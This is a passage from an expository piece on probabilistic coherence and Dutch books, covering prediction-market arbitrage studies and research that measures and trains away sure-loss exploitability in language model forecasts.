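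Gebele and colleagues counted a trade as arbitrage only if the trader acquired every NO share in the group during roughly the ten seconds before the conversion. They estimate total profits of $1.12 million, including $32,000 from traders who bought a complete set and waited for the result. That total is less than a twentieth of what Saguillo and colleagues found in similar markets. Gebele's stricter test excludes deliberate arbitrage that took a few minutes, while Saguillo's includes some lucky bets, so the amount taken without risk probably lies between the two estimates.

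The conversion tool works in only one direction, which allows a rough test of the argument about competition. It doesn't help a trader who finds that all the YES shares together cost 0.98. That trader has to buy them and wait, perhaps for six months, to earn two cents. In a sample of order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found that inconsistent prices were much rarer in the direction where the tool works, and limited evidence suggests that they also disappeared faster there. Competition seems to remove inconsistencies more thoroughly when arbitrage is quick and does not tie up money.

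The Polymarket figures measure incoherence in a market's prices, which can arise when coherent traders disagree, so it is harder to say who was irrational. Suppose one trader has a credence of 0.40 in YES and sells a YES share for $0.45. An hour later, another trader has a credence of 0.40 in NO and sells a NO share for $0.45. Both are coherent, and each expects to gain $0.05. But anyone who bought both shares paid $0.90 for a certain $1, so the two sellers together lost $0.10.

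### Betting against a language model's forecasts

A language model that gives probabilities can be treated as a bookmaker who posts prices. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) calculate how much an arbitrageur could be sure of winning from such a bookmaker. They measure the loss using an imagined automatic dealer, called a logarithmic market maker, instead of dividing it by the stakes. This dealer raises its price as a trader buys and lowers it as the trader sells. The trader's profit is limited because each purchase makes the next one more expensive.

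If a trader moves the dealer's price for a proposition from *q* to *p*, the trader gains ln(*p*/*q*) if the proposition is true and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it is false. Suppose the forecaster gives *a* to a proposition and *b* to its negation. The trader moves the two prices to a pair that adds up to 1, chosen so that the total gain is the same whichever is true. That gain is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

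The trader's gain is 0.041 for the careless woman, who has credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain. Paleka and colleagues count a gain of 0.01 or more as a failed check, so credences of 0.55 and 0.55 would only just fail. Their measure is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.99 and 0.21 add up to 1.2, as the careless woman's do, and so are equally far from coherence, but the trader's gain is 0.145. This makes sense if a mistake about a near-certainty is worse than a mistake of the same size about a toss-up.

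*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) again measures the loss per unit staked. It searches for the most damaging book on a whole set of forecasts, whereas Paleka and colleagues check selected relations between forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about a stock's return the next day, which they divided into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the certain and impossible ones. Each question went to the model in a separate session, as if from a different user, and a linear program then found the most damaging book.

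In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833. At prices equal to the model's probabilities, a trader could buy a bet on each of them and sell a bet on the combination, for a sure profit of 0.0334 on a total stake of 3, or 0.011 per unit staked.

Averaged over 100 combinations of stock and date, the potential loss ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On a total stake of $1,000, those losses would be $2 and $199. The models' accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores per question between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues also found this pattern across models. The training data for some of the models Andrews and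 Sarkar tested may have included the stock returns, which would affect those models' accuracy scores.

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes forecasts incoherent, and found that irrelevant remarks could greatly increase the potential loss. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or had a phone battery at 70%, increased it. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from saying that the user felt optimistic about the stock, or that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Such a remark increases the potential loss most when it moves the answers about an event and its opposite in the same direction.

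When Andrews and Sarkar asked the same question five times, 95% of the answers were identical, so random variation explains little of the incoherence. Asking about all 14 events in one message reduced the potential loss almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. But adding questions about how two stocks would move together raised the potential loss by 0.0024 per unit staked. Extra questions can never lower the largest possible loss, so a low loss on 14 events doesn't show that a model is coherent about everything else.

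Nobody can trade at these prices, and Andrews and Sarkar present the profits as a measure of incoherence rather than as money anyone could earn. A company that let a language model set prices for real bets would risk losing money this way, although it could ask the model for all its prices at once.

### Consistent in one conversation, inconsistent across several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared the two ways of asking, using questions about future events in politics, economics and other areas. They tested three models on 30 groups of related questions: ten on a claim and its negation, ten on claims of increasing strength, and ten on two wordings of the same claim. The table shows some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in separate chats and the potential loss they imply.

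| Pair of claims | Answers | Sure loss per unit staked |
|---|---|---|
| China will, or will not, blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 | 35% and 88% | 0.115 |
| Nvidia's share price will close below $150, or below $140, on some day in 2026 | 80% and 90% | 0.050 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan will cause at least 1,000 deaths, or a four-figure death toll, before 2027 | 3% and 10% | 0.035 |

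When Filbry and colleagues asked the questions in separate chats, the models' answers broke the laws of probability in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and question type. When they asked the same questions in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of cases and Gemma 4, an open model from Google, failed in one case out of 30.

Filbry and colleagues counted violations without measuring their size, so a model off by one percentage point counts the same as one off by 23. Some violations may also be random, since the models' answers were partly random and each chat started afresh.

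Training on human text gives one reason to expect language models to be incoherent across conversations. Suppose the training text comes equally from two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. The first writes 70% of the formal texts and the second writes 70% of the casual ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.70 when asked formally and 0.30 when asked casually. An opponent can buy a bet on the claim at 0.30 and sell one at 0.70, for a sure gain of 0.40. Dragonevskiy proves a general version of this result and points out that the model has made no error in predicting text, because style is evidence about who is writing. But a user's style is not evidence about whether the claim is true, and more data of the same kind would not remove the problem.

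Dragonevskiy measured the potential loss for four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The measure chosen in advance, the median loss on small groups of related claims, was at most 0.024 for every model, below the planned threshold of 0.05 for abandoning the project. A later analysis of the same data compared answers to yes-or-no questions in Russian with answers to true-or-false questions in English. Betting on the differences would have yielded an average sure profit of 0.15 per unit staked against the smallest model and 0.064 against the largest. For example, buying a one-unit bet at 0.40 in one format and selling it at 0.70 in the other makes 0.30 on two units staked, or 0.15 per unit. Because the formats were in different languages, part of the gap may reflect how well a small model handles each language.

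The losses were concentrated on topics where the models had the least knowledge. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median loss was 0.43 on claims about which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 on claims about which of two rivers is longer. These books used either a claim and its negation or two versions of the same claim, so the maximum possible loss was 0.5. To lose that much on a claim and its negation, the model would have to assign both a probability of 1 or both a probability of 0.

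### Training the losses away

In the early training runs, Dragonevskiy penalised the smallest model for wrong answers and for the best opponent's profit. Its median loss on claims and their negations fell from 0.237 to an average of 0.003 over four runs. But in two of the runs, its accuracy on questions that required a chain of reasoning fell to chance. Some models had begun to give every claim a probability of 0.5, which no opponent can exploit but gives a user no information. Others gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but factually wrong.

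After Dragonevskiy added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, eight of ten new runs met the standard for stability, and another narrowly missed it. The average profit from comparing formats was 0.041, against 0.116 for models trained only to answer correctly, and factual accuracy was about the same. The penalty alone did not reduce this profit, so the opponent seems to have caused the reduction. At 7 billion parameters, one of four runs still ended with the model guessing on factual questions, although four later runs with different settings did not.

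An easier way to remove a sure loss is to leave the model unchanged and replace its answers with the nearest coherent ones. When Dragonevskiy tried this, the share of correct answers rose by 8.5 percentage points for claims and their negations but fell by about 3 points for different versions of the same claim. The fall is consistent with the theorem that moving to the nearest coherent credences improves the Brier score in every possible world, because a better Brier score doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose a model gives 0.55 to one version of a true claim and 0.20 to the other. The nearest coherent credences are 0.375 for both. This change improves the Brier score from 0.84 to 0.78, but it reduces the number of versions on the right side of 0.5 from one to zero.

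Dragonevskiy's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and he or she wrote the plans for the experiments in advance but kept them privately instead of registering them. The opponent was part of the training program, so its profits were potential losses and no money changed hands.

### Poor results when nobody is betting

Arkes and colleagues give an example of how much harm a coherent belief can do. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 0.01 that it does, is coherent. A similar belief within the South African government under Thabo Mbeki delayed treatment and, by one estimate, led to about 330,000 deaths. Someone with a credence of 0.999 that HIV causes AIDS, and 0.01 that it does not, is incoherent, but an opponent could take only 0.0045 per unit staked, and the belief would have led to treatment.

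Incoherence can still make an agent worse at a task, especially one that requires revising beliefs. Filbry and colleagues had language models identify an unknown protein by choosing experiments, and gave them all the relevant probabilities. They compared the models with a program that updated by exact conditioning. When the models answered without writing out any reasoning, their final probability for the correct protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than the program's. With reasoning switched on, the best model matched the program. On a harder version that has no formula for the solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the program only when it could run code. Each model had all the information it needed in one conversation, so these results do not show how well models keep their beliefs consistent across several conversations.

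Reason and colleagues isolated the effect of incoherence more precisely by studying how a model selects which data to collect next. The usual aim is to collect the data that will reduce the model's uncertainty the most. One formula subtracts the model's expected uncertainty after seeing the data from its current uncertainty. Another replaces the current uncertainty with the uncertainty of the model's expected future prediction. A coherent model's current prediction equals its expected future prediction, so both formulas always give the same result for it.

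Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.5 in rain and can check either the sky or a barometer. If she checks the sky, her credence will move to 0.9 or 0.7, with equal chances. If she checks the barometer, it will move to 0.8 or 0.2, also with equal chances. We can measure uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit.

| | Expected future credence | Gain by the first formula | Gain by the second formula |
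|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Barometer | 0.5 | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |

The first formula favours looking at the sky, because she will be more confident of rain whatever she sees there. But she can predict most of that change in advance, so she would learn little from looking. An opponent could also exploit the predictable change, but only up to a limit set by the gap between her current and expected future predictions. Even without an opponent, she risks choosing the less informative observation.

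Reason and colleagues tested eight kinds of approximate model on 1,000 simulated problems. The two formulas led to different choices of data in between 26% and 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and for every model the first formula led to less accurate predictions on average. A third standard formula, which measures how far each new prediction is likely to move from the current one, led to different choices from the second in only 1% to 20% of decisions. With exact conditioning, the formulas always led to the same choices.

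In a simpler problem, a model that used the first formula chose worse data than random selection would have. With the second formula, the same model was just as incoherent but did almost as well as one that updated exactly, so choosing a suitable formula removed most of the damage.

A model's incoherence was a good indicator of how distorted the first formula's scores were, but not of how much predictive accuracy would be lost when the formulas disagreed. That loss depended mainly on how accurate the model was to begin with. Two of the eight models were about equally incoherent, but the formulas disagreed in 80% of decisions for one and 26% for the other. Each disagreement also reduced predictive accuracy over eight times as much for the first model as for the second.
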